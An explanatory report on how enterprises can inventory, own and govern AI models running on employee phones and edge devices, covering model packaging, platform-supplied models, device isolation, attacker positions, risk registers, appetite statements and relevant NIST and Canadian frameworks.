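# Managing the Risks of AI on Mobile and Edge Devices in an Enterprise Risk Program

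## AI models on phones and edge devices: the background

On-device AI uses a model that is stored and run on the user's own device instead of on a remote server. "Edge device" is a broader term for any machine that processes data where it is produced, such as a phone, camera, vehicle or industrial controller. Developers usually train the model centrally and then send copies to the devices, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security explains in its July 2026 guidance on edge AI. The device then performs inference, which means using the trained model to turn an input into an output.

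An enterprise risk program is the process an organization uses to find its risks, assign each one an owner, score them and decide what to do about them. On-device AI makes this process harder because the data, the model file and the means of switching the model off are all on hardware that the organization may not control. The phone may belong to an employee or a customer, and it may be stolen or lying unused in a drawer.

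Some organizations ship a model inside their own app, so they control the model but often not the phone it runs on. Others have staff whose phones come with AI built in. These organizations may control the phones, but Apple or Google chooses the model. Many organizations are in both positions, including the invented firm used as an example from here on. Its field-service app contains a fine-tuned language model, meaning a general model that the firm trained further for its own work. The app is on 10,000 staff phones, of which the company owns 7,000 and the staff own 3,000. The firm also has 500 AI cameras.

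### One request, four layers

Suppose a technician at the invented firm is in a basement without a signal and types a question about a fault code into the app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mobile AI attacks and defenses, divides the system that handles such a request into four layers.

The input interface comes first. It converts raw material from the keyboard, camera, microphone or another app into the form that the model accepts. It resizes photographs and rescales their pixel values. It splits text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on, each with its own number. The model receives only arrays of numbers, so tampering with the conversion changes the model's input, even if the technician typed the question correctly.

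The model artifact is a file that contains the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the order of the calculations, the vocabulary, and a specification of the inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Typical formats are .tflite for Google's LiteRT software and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML.

The runtime then loads the file into memory, sets aside working space and sends each calculation to the main processor, the graphics chip or the neural chip (NPU), which is designed for neural network arithmetic. The choice depends on which operations each chip supports and how much memory is free. According to an engineer's essay, *Mobile AI is different* (2026), even a single iPhone may run parts of one model on different chips. The runtime also generates code for those chips on the phone itself, which can take more than a minute for a large model. The same model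 file therefore runs as different code on different phones, so a test on one phone is weaker evidence about the others than it would be for ordinary software.

Huang and colleagues' fourth layer, hardware isolation, surrounds the calculation rather than adding a step to it. It determines whether the weights and intermediate results sit in ordinary memory, which the operating system can access, or in a protected area. Finally, the app turns the output numbers back into words and the technician reads the answer, with nothing having left the phone.

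An app that uses the operating system's own model reaches it indirectly. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) traced requests through Apple's service on a MacBook Pro by monitoring file reads, memory and power from the outside. The app called a system service, which opened sessions with two separate processes. One held two small safety models, which appear from their names to screen the request, and the other ran the main model on Apple's neural chip. An iPhone may divide the work differently, but in this arrangement much of the system is outside the app developer's control.

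### Fitting a model onto a phone

A phone has far less memory than a server, so developers shrink the model. The usual method is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The arithmetic is short:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 GB at 16 bits per weight and 1 GB at 4 bits. Real files are slightly larger because they also hold scaling factors and the vocabulary. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model needs 7.5 GB at 8 bits, close to the figure of about 8 GB that the same arithmetic gives.

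On a phone, the difference between 4 GB and 1 GB determines whether the model runs at all. *Mobile AI is different* estimates that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can reliably use about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. Users also have to download the file. Every build in Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a benchmark of models on current phones, uses 4 bits or fewer per weight. Simon found Apple's 20-billion-weight model in a 4.95 GB file, which works out to about 2 bits per weight.

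Rounding the weights changes the model, sometimes by more than a little, so tests should use the version that ships rather than the full-size original.

### What ships on phones in late 2026

Apple and Google now build language models into their operating systems. The table combines Apple's list of supported devices with the one in Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, which is documentation for app developers who want to send their own prompts to Google's model.

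| Built-in model | Phones that carry it |
|---|---|
| Apple AFM 3 Core (3 billion weights) | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 models, iPhone 17 |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max |
| Gemini Nano v2 | Galaxy Z Fold7, OnePlus 13, Xiaomi 15 and others |
| Gemini Nano v3 | Pixel 9 and 10 series, Galaxy S26 series and others |
| Gemini Nano v4 | Pixel 11 series, Galaxy Z Fold8 and Z Flip8 |

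Apple's larger model stays in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of its weights for each request, according to Apple's description of the models, which it built with Google. The September 2026 iPhones also get the larger model, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*. Apple staff have confirmed on the company's developer forum that the model now depends on the hardware, and that it can differ between devices in the same family running the same system version.

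The system version therefore doesn't reliably show what AI a phone has. According to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but its new assistant, Siri AI, needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and in September users had to join a waitlist for it. When Apple (2026) announced the assistant in June, it said Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China. Two employees with identical phones may have different assistants because they work in different countries or because only one of them joined the waitlist.

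Android varies even more. By April 2026 Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, according to Google (2026), and its fourth version derives from Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights Google publishes. The Galaxy S25 supports Google's ready-made summarizing and proofreading functions but is not listed as supporting free-form prompts. Gemini Intelligence is a set of assistant features that can carry out tasks in more than 40 apps. It requires Nano v3 or later and at least 12 GB of memory, 9to5Google reported in August. In November Google extended it to more devices, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*).

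Many of these services use hybrid processing, in which some requests run on the device and others go to a server, so a claim that a service runs on the device may not hold for every request. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for the server portion and promises that nobody can store or read the user's data there. Google's equivalent is Private AI Compute, described in InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* (2025). Hybrid processing is also common outside phones. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines edge AI by local inference, not by independence from the cloud, because devices often still depend on servers for updates, monitoring or fallback.

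An app developer can call the phone's built-in model or bring another. On the iPhone, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, developers call the built-in model through the Foundation Models framework and run other models through a new framework called Core AI. Calling the built-in model avoids a large download and leaves Apple or Google to protect the weights, but it gives the developer less control. Simon notes that developers cannot fix Apple's model at one version, and that Apple has withdrawn the small add-on files that once let them adapt it. A firm that wants its own fine-tuned model on an iPhone, as the invented firm does, has to ship the weights itself.

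An enterprise that relies on a platform's AI model also hands some of its duties to the vendor. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study for Google, advises system owners to understand which security responsibilities they implicitly delegate to vendors. This advice is more relevant now because far more phones have a platform-supplied model than in 2024.

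### Isolation, attestation and management

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the main operating system cannot read. Most phones use ARM's TrustZone, which splits the system into a normal world, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure world for small sensitive jobs such as guarding keys. Language models are hard to run in the secure world. Wu and colleagues explain that phone makers reserve only a little memory for it when the phone starts, and assign the neural chip to the normal world. In their test on a development board, the calculation before the first word of an answer took 30 seconds on the main processor in the secure world, against about 2 seconds on the neural chip in the normal world. A phone whose specification sheet lists a TEE may therefore still run its model outside it, and even when part of a model runs inside,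 the weights are not fully protected.

Attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, of which software the device is running. A server sends the phone a random number. The phone's security hardware signs that number and a record of the phone's software, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The server then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the organization can refuse data or credentials to a phone that fails the check. Attestation does not show whether the model's answers are good, and the server cannot check a phone that stays offline.

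Mobile device management (MDM) software lets an organization set policy on enrolled devices, such as requiring a passcode, installing an app or turning off a feature. It usually gives the organization much less control over phones that employees own. In practice, the invented firm therefore has two fleets, 7,000 company phones and 3,000 personal ones, although both have the same app and model weights.

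### What the server operator has

Despite these drawbacks, organizations run AI models on devices because doing so has practical benefits. Data processed on the phone can stay there, and the app can respond without waiting for a network or even having a connection. The developer also pays no server fee per request. However, the Canadian Centre warns that edge AI does not guarantee privacy, partly because many devices have cloud services turned on by default. Small models are also less capable than large ones. Simon reports that Apple's guide for developers advises against using the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

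Despite the benefits, a company that puts its model on devices gives up several things that a server operator takes for granted, most obviously custody of the weights. When a company serves its model from a data center, users send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay secured in the data center. The invented firm has handed out 10,000 copies of its weights, and anyone who gets hold of one phone can study the copy for months without the firm noticing.

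A server operator also has only one version to patch, and once it replaces the faulty file, every user gets the correction at their next request. Phones, however, update when their owners allow it, and the Canadian Centre lists delayed patching and oversight among the drawbacks of offline operation. An organization may not even be able to choose the version of a built-in model. Three generations of Gemini Nano, for example, are now in use.

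AI on a phone also leaves less complete logs than AI on a server, which can record every request and answer. According to Google, AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, keeps no record of either after processing. This helps protect the employee's privacy but leaves an investigator with little to examine. An app with its own model can write a log, but the log stays on the phone until the phone next connects, if it ever does.

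A server can enforce rate limits by counting requests per account and slowing down anyone who sends thousands. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and query it as many times as they like, which makes prolonged trial and error easy. AICore enforces quotas for each app and refuses requests from apps in the background, but Google sets those limits, and they cover only the shared model, not one that an app supplies itself.

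A model on a device is also harder to shut off than one on a server. A server operator that discovers a dangerous fault can stop the service within minutes. A model that works without a connection is useful to a technician in a basement, but it also keeps running after its owner has withdrawn it, unless the app contains a check that stops it.

### Three positions for an attacker

Attacks on such a system differ with the attacker's position. Huang and colleagues distinguish three positions, which correspond roughly to the input, the file and the running program.

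An attacker who supplies input to the model does not tamper with the app or the phone. For the invented firm, this could be a customer whose emailed work order contains misleading text, or someone who puts a printed pattern in front of a camera. The attacker aims to make an otherwise intact model produce a wrong or harmful output.

An attacker who has a copy of the app also has its model file, and needs no access to anyone else's phone. The attacker could be a former employee who kept the app or a competitor who bought an unwiped used handset. Either can copy the weights for reuse or alter them, though an altered copy harms other people only if it reaches their devices. Huang and colleagues judge that getting a copy of the model is often more practical than controlling a victim's input.

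The remaining attacker can observe or interfere with the model as it runs on the device, when weights that were encrypted in storage must be decrypted and the user's questions pass through memory. Malicious software that has taken over a phone's operating system gives this access. Attackers can also get it by installing analysis tools on a phone they own, so anyone with a copy of the app can often do this at will. An attacker using their own phone stands to gain the model, while one with access to an employee's phone could also get whatever that employee typed, photographed or said.

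## Giving mobile AI an owner and a place in the risk program

Each of these attackers threatens something a different team looks after. The app's designers deal with misleading input, whoever protects the company's trade secrets deals with a copied model file, and the team that manages phones deals with a hijacked phone. An enterprise risk program has to make one person accountable for each risk and let leadership compare it with the company's other risks.

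### How a risk reaches the leadership

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on this process for organizations of any kind. The newest version, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), is a draft open for comment until December 7. It treats all technology risks together. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists among them the Internet of Things and "super intelligence," the term US agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026. The draft puts more emphasis on risk capacity, the most an organization can lose and still survive. The 2023 edition, by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, has the same title and sets out the process in detail.

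Senior leaders first state a risk appetite, the kind and amount of risk they will accept to pursue the organization's aims. Managers below them turn it into specific limits, called risk tolerances. In one example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is for email to work for most of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption lasts more than five minutes during core hours.

Information then flows up from the people who run each system. They keep a risk register, with a row for each risk that gives its likelihood, impact, owner and status. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, want each row to describe a complete scenario, including the threat, the weakness, the asset and the resulting harm. "Lost phones" is too vague for anyone to estimate its likelihood or cost. A usable row for the invented firm might read: "A thief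 picks up a technician's personal phone, which has no passcode, and reads the access codes to customers' buildings saved in the app." The row also records whether the firm will accept the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it (through insurance, for instance) or avoid it by giving up the activity.

Each level of the organization combines the risk registers from the level below. A risk manager puts the ratings on a common scale, merges duplicates and leaves out minor entries. At the top, technology risks join financial, legal and staffing risks in an enterprise risk register, which shows the effects on money, reputation and mission separately. Leaders select and rank the most important entries to form the enterprise risk profile. They use this profile to allocate budgets and adjust the risk appetite, and the cycle starts again.

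The invented firm might have separate registers for the app, the phones and the cameras. The app and phone registers will probably both include lost phones. The risk manager who merges them should still keep customer data and model weights in separate rows because, as Quinn and colleagues point out, losing different kinds of information can have different likelihoods and impacts.

Combining registers can also reveal a risk that no single team would rate highly. Suppose the firm's expenses, sales and training apps all use the phone's built-in model. Each team reasonably records a faulty model update as a nuisance, but one bad update would affect all three apps on the same day. Quinn and colleagues suggest that such a combined risk may need its own row in the register.

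Few mobile AI risks will or should reach the enterprise risk profile. Quinn and colleagues warn against overwhelming a small staff with thousands of scenarios. The risk of someone stealing the firm's model can stay in the app's risk register if the firm would lose only a few months' lead over competitors. The risk of a withdrawn model still giving technicians unsafe electrical advice belongs much higher, because someone could die.

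### Why mobile AI falls between teams

Most large companies already have several teams whose work touches AI on phones, and each sees part of it. The mobile management team knows which phones the company has enrolled and which apps are on them. Its console lists the invented firm's app by name and version number and does not show the model inside. The application security team reviews the app's code, but the model's weights are a data file, and a code scanner cannot detect whether the model gives bad advice.

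An AI governance committee typically reviews projects and purchases. It will see the firm's own model before launch but may never see a built-in assistant, because the assistant arrives in an operating system update. Privacy staff look for personal data going to outside parties, so they may approve a feature that its vendor calls "on-device" even though some requests go to a server. The product team understands the app best, but it also has a release date to meet, so it is a poor judge of whether the release is safe enough.

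All five teams can therefore do their jobs well without anyone examining the AI on the phone. Personal devices make this worse. Quinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that phones, tablets and staff-owned devices have made it harder for organizations to know what computing devices they use, and that an organization cannot fully quantify the risk to assets it has not recorded.

Responsibility is also unsettled between companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists future work, including clarifying the roles of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong. The invented firm developed its app's model and is at most a deployer of Apple's.

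### Dividing the decisions

None of these teams has authority over all of "mobile AI", so it is better to divide up the decisions than to hand them all to one team. Each decision should have one named person who makes it and a list of people that person must consult first. Quinn and colleagues' 2025 report suggests a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. The invented firm could start with a simpler table.

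| Decision | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tests that every AI model must pass | Head of AI governance | Product, application security |
| Release a new version of the app's model | Head of product | Application security, AI governance |
| Choose which customer data the app keeps on the phone | Privacy officer | Product, application security |
| Allow or block built-in AI on company phones | Head of mobile management | Privacy, AI governance |
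| Allow the app on personal phones | Head of field operations | Mobile management, privacy |
| Stop a faulty model | Application security's duty officer | Nobody beforehand |
| Accept a risk above the agreed tolerance | Chief operating officer | Chief risk officer |

The duty officer should not have to call a meeting before stopping a model. An unnecessary stop sends technicians back to paper manuals for a few hours, while a delay could injure someone. A business where stopping the model is dangerous would need a different rule and a tested fallback.

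Each risk also needs an owner, who may not be the person who applies the controls. Under the standard in Quinn and colleagues' 2023 edition, the owner must keep up with the conditions that affect the risk, be accountable for it, and have the authority to manage it. At the invented firm, the head of field operations should own the risk that the app gives dangerous advice, because they run the work and can order technicians to stop using the app. Application security may have found the problem and may have to fix it, but it cannot give that order. The 500 cameras also need an owner, perhaps the manager responsible for the sites where they are installed.

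### What the published frameworks cover

None of the main frameworks provides this division ready-made. They are voluntary for private companies, so a firm can take the useful parts of each, as long as it still meets its legal duties.

*Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (SP 800-124 Revision 2), by Howell, Franklin and colleagues (2023), is the obvious starting point for the phones. It covers company-issued and personal phones and tablets, from selection to disposal, and deals with lost handsets, misconfigured devices and unapproved services. This advice still applies to phones that run AI. However, the guidelines date from May 2023, before Google and Apple built general-purpose language models into their phones, and none of their section headings mentions AI. They also exclude laptops, as well as general Internet of Things devices, which typically lack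 a full operating system. That probably excludes the firm's cameras, although an AI camera is more powerful than the simple devices this exclusion was written for.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, starts from the AI instead of the device. It groups the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and calls for organizations to assign roles and document their risk tolerances, but does not prescribe the tolerances. It also recommends managing AI risk within the wider enterprise program, in a passage that Quinn and colleagues quote. That recommendation is a good reason not to build a separate hierarchy of AI registers. But the framework is meant for AI of every kind, so a firm has to work out for itself what "manage" means for a model on a phone that has been offline for a month.

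ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and audits an organization uses to govern its AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against it, which may reassure customers. But the company chooses which of its AI the system covers, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's certificate covers the AI in its mobile apps or only the AI in its data center.

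A company that already organizes its security around NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework may prefer the Cyber AI Profile, which adapts that framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defense and thwarting attacks that use AI. Participants at a NIST workshop on the profile in January 2026 raised governance challenges and the need for consistent terms, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST had not yet released the next draft when it published that summary in August 2026, so a company that builds on the profile now should expect to revise its work.

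NIST is also preparing control overlays, which are selections from its catalog of security controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. It renamed the project COSIS in October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, none specific to devices: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. The overlays are meant to cover components such as model weights, so parts of them should help the invented firm. It will still have to judge which controls work when the weights are on a technician's own phone.

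The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote its guidance specifically for edge AI, so it applies to the firm's cameras as well as its phones. The guidance has three pillars: defending against adversaries who use AI, protecting the AI systems themselves, and protecting users and business processes. It calls for an inventory sorted into risk tiers and, where possible, a model bill of materials that records each model's origin and version. Each AI system should have its own identity and access only to what it needs. The organization should erase retired devices securely, and people should be able to shut down an autonomous system without relying on its cooperation.

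The Canadian Centre also recommends an exercise the firm could try on a single camera before writing any policy. Staff ask what the device decides by itself, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it, and what they would fall back on.

The guidance is for practitioners, however, and does not cover risk appetite, risk owners or who may accept a risk. A company could follow all of it and still have nobody authorized to decide whether to put its model on 3,000 personal phones. The hypothetical firm would do best to base risk ownership and roll-up on NIST's enterprise risk guide, its AI controls on the Canadian guidance, and phone management on SP 800-124. ISO/IEC 42001 is worth the cost mainly if customers ask for the certificate.

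### Writing an appetite statement that can settle a choice

The firm's leaders might first write something like this:

> The company has a low appetite for AI risk and will use AI on mobile devices responsibly.

A more useful statement names what they will and will not put up with:

> The company accepts that a competitor may obtain the app's model from a phone. It does not accept customer data being on a phone if it cannot erase that data, or a model still giving safety advice more than three days after the company withdraws it.

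Suppose the product team wants the next version of the app to save site photographs and building access codes on the phone, so the model can use them in basements that have no signal. The firm has to decide whether the 3,000 personal phones should get this version.

Under the vague statement, the head of mobile management can oppose the plan by citing the "low appetite", while the head of product can support it by pointing out that encrypting the data is "responsible". Both readings fit the statement, so whoever has more influence will decide, and a similar decision next year may go the other way.

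The more specific statement sets separate rules for the model and the customer data. The model can go on personal phones because the leaders have accepted that someone may copy it. Customer data can go only on phones from which the firm can erase it. Technicians who enroll their phones, so that the firm can delete its own data without touching their photographs, get the full version. The others get a version that saves nothing about customers. If the product team thinks this is too strict, it can try to persuade the leaders to change the relevant sentence.

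The limit is three days because an offline phone cannot receive an order to stop. If the limit were zero, the firm would probably breach its own risk appetite the first time it withdrew a model. Managers can set tolerances within the limit, and might require a withdrawn model to stop on 99% of phones within 24 hours and on all of them within 72. On a fleet of 10,000, up to 100 phones could still be running the model after the first day. Since some of those phones will be offline, the app needs a built-in check that stops the model when the phone has been out of contact for too long.

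A risk tolerance set for other assets may not suit an AI model. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a university that tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, provided that nobody stores sensitive data on them. The same tolerance would allow the invented firm to lose 1,000 of its 10,000 phones. Limiting the number of losses makes some sense for customer data, because each phone holds only the records of its own technician's customers. It makes little sense for the model's weights, because every phone holds the same copy and one stolen phone can expose as much as a thousand. The leaders have to decide whether they can accept any theft of the model. If they can't, they should reconsider putting it on phones.

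Vague risk appetite statements do less harm when precise tolerances already exist. In another of Quinn and colleagues' examples, a healthcare board has a "low risk appetite" for poor access control. That statement would decide very little by itself, but it is backed by a rule that every critical healthcare application must use multi-factor authentication. Mobile AI is so new that managers may not have written any such rules for it yet.

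### How the arrangement fails

A risk may have no effective owner even if the register lists one. If the entry is "IT" or "the AI committee", no particular person has to act when a customer reports dangerous advice. A named owner may also have changed jobs or lost the relevant authority in a reorganization, which is why Quinn and colleagues recommend reviewing ownership periodically. A quick test is to ask each named owner what they could order someone to stop today. Anyone who would need another department's permission is probably the wrong owner.

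Duplicate registers can also contain conflicting responses to the same risk. Application security might record the theft of customer data from phones as a risk that it is reducing through encryption. Mobile management might accept the same risk because it can wipe lost phones, while the privacy team lists it as "under review". Leadership may then count one risk three times, or assume that three partial responses add up to a complete one. Quinn and colleagues offer two ways to handle conflicting responses in a combined register: a separate row for each response, or a single row that lists them all. They accept that different circumstances may justify different responses, but want someone to find out why the responses differ. There is rarely a good reason when the entries concern the same app on the same phones. The firm should then agree on one row and one owner, and keep the original reference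 numbers so that people can trace where the entry came from.

People also accept risks they have no authority to accept, often without realizing it. Suppose a regional manager lets 200 phones skip an app update during a busy week. The manager sees this as a scheduling decision, but the old version contains a model that the firm has withdrawn. Those 200 phones are 2% of the fleet, enough on their own to break the 99% limit. If four other regions do the same, 1,000 phones will be running the old model, and nobody will have approved that total.

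Quinn and colleagues treat such exceptions as implicit acceptance of risk, which the organization needs to communicate like any other acceptance. The invented firm should therefore record each exception in the register with an approver's name and an expiry date. A manager who cannot meet a limit also needs a legitimate way to report that. In Quinn and colleagues' process, the people who run the system take the problem to the managers above them, who can grant an exception, change the tolerance or require stronger security. If no affordable measure makes the risk acceptable, the organization has to avoid the risk, even if that means redesigning the system. The regional manager's problem may have a cheaper solution, such as updating the phones overnight.

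## Finding and classifying the AI on the fleet

A manager who postpones an app update can judge the risk only if someone has recorded which model the old version contains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security treats an inventory as the basis for every other measure in its guidance. It recommends searching for every form of AI, including features embedded in products that nobody bought as AI. The invented firm would need to search phone operating systems, browsers, its own app, other companies' apps, and equipment such as cameras.

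The firm can use four kinds of evidence. An MDM inventory lists enrolled devices with their hardware models, system versions and managed apps. App analysis identifies the components in an app's installation file. Network records show which servers a device contacted, and suppliers can answer questions about their products. How much each helps depends on where the AI is.

### Operating systems

The MDM inventory is the place to start looking for built-in AI. The firm can compare each phone's hardware model and system version with Apple's and Google's lists of supported devices. This identifies the phones that could run the vendor's model, but it doesn't show whether an employee has the assistant turned on.

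App analysis adds little because the model is part of the operating system, not an app that the firm can inspect. Network records also help little, since a request handled on the phone creates no traffic. If the request goes to a server, the firm at best sees an encrypted connection to Apple or Google, which also handle the phone's backups and notifications. Neither company is likely to fill in a questionnaire for one customer, so the firm will have to rely on their published documentation.

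Someone therefore has to check some phones by hand. If the company phones come in six hardware models, run two system versions and are used in two countries, there are 24 combinations. One person could check the settings on one phone of each combination in a day or two, and repeat the check after every major system update. For personal phones, the firm may have to ask the owners.

### Browsers and the Chrome model

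A software inventory normally lists a browser by name and version, which can leave out an AI model the browser has downloaded. In May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome was downloading Google's Gemini Nano model to computers without asking their users. A reporter checked this for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* and found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted the folder from the first computer, the file came back within minutes.

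*The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security company TrendAI, gives the model's size as 4.27 GB. It warns that any HTTPS website can then run the model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit.

Google did not dispute the download in its statement to Engadget. It said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, for scam detection and for developers, without sending users' data to the cloud. It added that Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources, and that in February it had begun rolling out a switch that lets users remove it themselves.

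According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, last updated November 2026), Chrome normally downloads Gemini Nano when a website or other software first calls one of the browser's AI functions that needs it. Chrome tests the graphics chip, then picks a larger variant of the model (about 4 billion weights), a smaller one (about 2 billion), or none if the computer is too weak. Google (2024) tells developers that the user must first have clicked or typed on the page, but clicking a button marked "Summarize" is hardly informed consent to a download of several gigabytes.

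Google also says in its documentation that Chrome doesn't automatically download a model again after removing it. This seems to conflict with the file that came back, but it may apply only when Chrome itself removes the model. By August, Google was warning users that deleting the files by hand would not prevent future downloads, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026).

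A US defense configuration guide from May 2025, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), already told administrators to check that Chrome on Windows was set not to download the model. Microsoft documents the same setting for its Edge browser, so a search should cover Edge too.

On laptops, the reliable method is to search the disk for the model file, which Chrome names weights.bin. Analyzing Chrome's installer would miss the file because the model is downloaded later. Network records might show the download, but not the model's later use. The search results also go out of date, because Chrome looks for a new model each time it starts and can switch models while running. A browser without the file may still have AI features. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google as saying that some features don't use the local models and may still run without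 them.

None of this shows that Chrome has put a model on anyone's phone. Google's documentation says that these models "aren't available on mobile devices" and that Chrome for Android and iOS does not yet support the functions that use them. In reply to *Question about availability of AI APIs in Chrome for Android* (Peña, 2025), Chrome product manager Kenji Baheux said that Google was interested in supporting Android but gave no date.

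Chrome on a phone can still include AI of another kind, the browsing assistant Gemini in Chrome, which Google made available to all Android users in the US in August 2026 (Dsilva, 2026). For paying subscribers, it can also carry out tasks such as booking parking. The firm should record the assistant separately from any model stored on the phone. As in the desktop case, a phone app that the firm approved years ago can acquire a model while its name in the inventory stays the same.

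### Other companies' apps

On phones that the firm fully manages, MDM can list the installed apps. Many Android phones have a work profile, a separate area that the organization manages, and the list leaves out apps the employee installed outside it. This applies even if the company owns the phone, according to Bayton's *Can organisations see applications outside of the work profile?* and Microsoft's *Intune discovered apps list seems to list personal apps*. Microsoft also warns that apps in its console that look personal may be system apps that Android has duplicated in the work profile. Jamf's *Work Profile for Employee-Owned Devices* describes Apple's enrollment for personal devices as having the same privacy model. A technician could therefore use a personal chatbot app to photograph a customer's control panel, and the app would never appear in the firm's records.

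App analysis can find AI in an app whose name doesn't suggest it. SC Media's *Lookout launches tool to identify software exposure risk in mobile apps* (2026) describes one such product, which inspects compiled Android and iPhone apps, lists their components and lets a security team search its fleet for a particular component. An analyst would look for model files and AI software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code that app makers build into their apps. This method misses models that the app downloads later and AI that runs on the app maker's server, because in the server case the app may contain only an ordinary web request.

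Network records can reveal an app that contacts a known AI provider directly. If the app maker's server passes the data on to that provider, the records show only the app maker. A company that routes its phones' work traffic through its own gateway can at least log the destinations, but it cannot monitor exchanges within the phone or personal apps on mobile data this way. For such a company, Help Net Security's *Organizations can’t see much of their mobile AI activity* goes too far in reporting that web gateways and proxies cannot monitor exchanges between apps, on-device models and outside clouds.

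The remaining option is to ask the app maker which AI the app uses, what data it receives and whether another company processes that data. A large firm may have hundreds of apps on its phones, so it makes sense to start with those that handle customer records.

### The firm's own app

The product team knows about the language model it put in the app, but it may have overlooked models that came with third-party code, such as a small vision model in a barcode-scanning SDK. Analyzing the finished app file finds models that the developers would not mention, but the firm still has to ask the suppliers of the base model and the SDKs where their models came from. It should record the answers in a model bill of materials.

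If the app downloads its model separately, the app version in the MDM console won't identify the model. The firm's download server can record that a phone fetched a new model, but not that the app loaded it. A better method is to have the app report a hash of its model whenever it connects. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. This method works on personal phones the firm doesn't manage, and it also shows which phones have stopped reporting.

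### Equipment bought for another purpose

MDM rarely covers cameras, door-entry systems or vehicles, so the search begins with purchase records and a walk around each site. Network records are more useful for this equipment than for phones because a fixed camera usually stays on the company's network and contacts the same few servers. The security team can use them to find unlisted equipment and traffic to a supplier's cloud, but not to tell whether a device runs AI locally. App analysis covers only the phone app that controls the equipment, and examining the equipment's firmware (its built-in software) is specialist work.

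The firm therefore depends heavily on its suppliers' answers. It should ask whether a product detects, classifies, predicts or decides anything, rather than whether it uses AI, because a salesperson may call these functions "analytics" and honestly answer no. It should also ask whether a firmware update could add such functions to cameras already installed.

The Canadian Centre counts even systems of simple if-then rules as edge AI, because an attacker could do harm by raising an alarm threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. Applied literally, this definition would put every thermostat in the inventory. The firm could reasonably include only those simple rules that control machinery or affect decisions about people.

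### How much organizations can see

Surveys suggest that few organizations have done all this, but the most quoted figures come from companies that sell tools for it. Lookout (2026), which sells software for finding AI on phones, published a survey in June with the analyst firm ZK Research. Lookout reported that 93% of security executives were confident in their AI governance, while 72% of organizations could not audit the AI SDKs inside everyday apps and 59% of mobile AI traffic was hidden from network tools.

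The last figure is doubtful. In April, Lookout announced what appears to be the same survey, with the same 72%, but said that nearly 60% of *organizations* could not monitor AI on mobile devices. The April version is more believable because executives can't measure the share of traffic that their tools don't detect. Lookout also said in April that it had commissioned the survey, which the June release calls "independent". Neither announcement gives the number of respondents.

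NowSecure's *95% of organizations use AI in mobile apps* (2026) gives more detail about its method. The company, which also sells mobile app security, commissioned a survey of 485 senior mobile app security leaders at North American organizations with at least 1,000 employees. *NowSecure warns of AI oversight gap in mobile apps* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 74% had a formal AI governance policy, but 37% did not monitor how the AI behaves. The respondents came from online panels, so the stated 4-point margin of error doesn't account for differences between panel members and leaders outside the panels.

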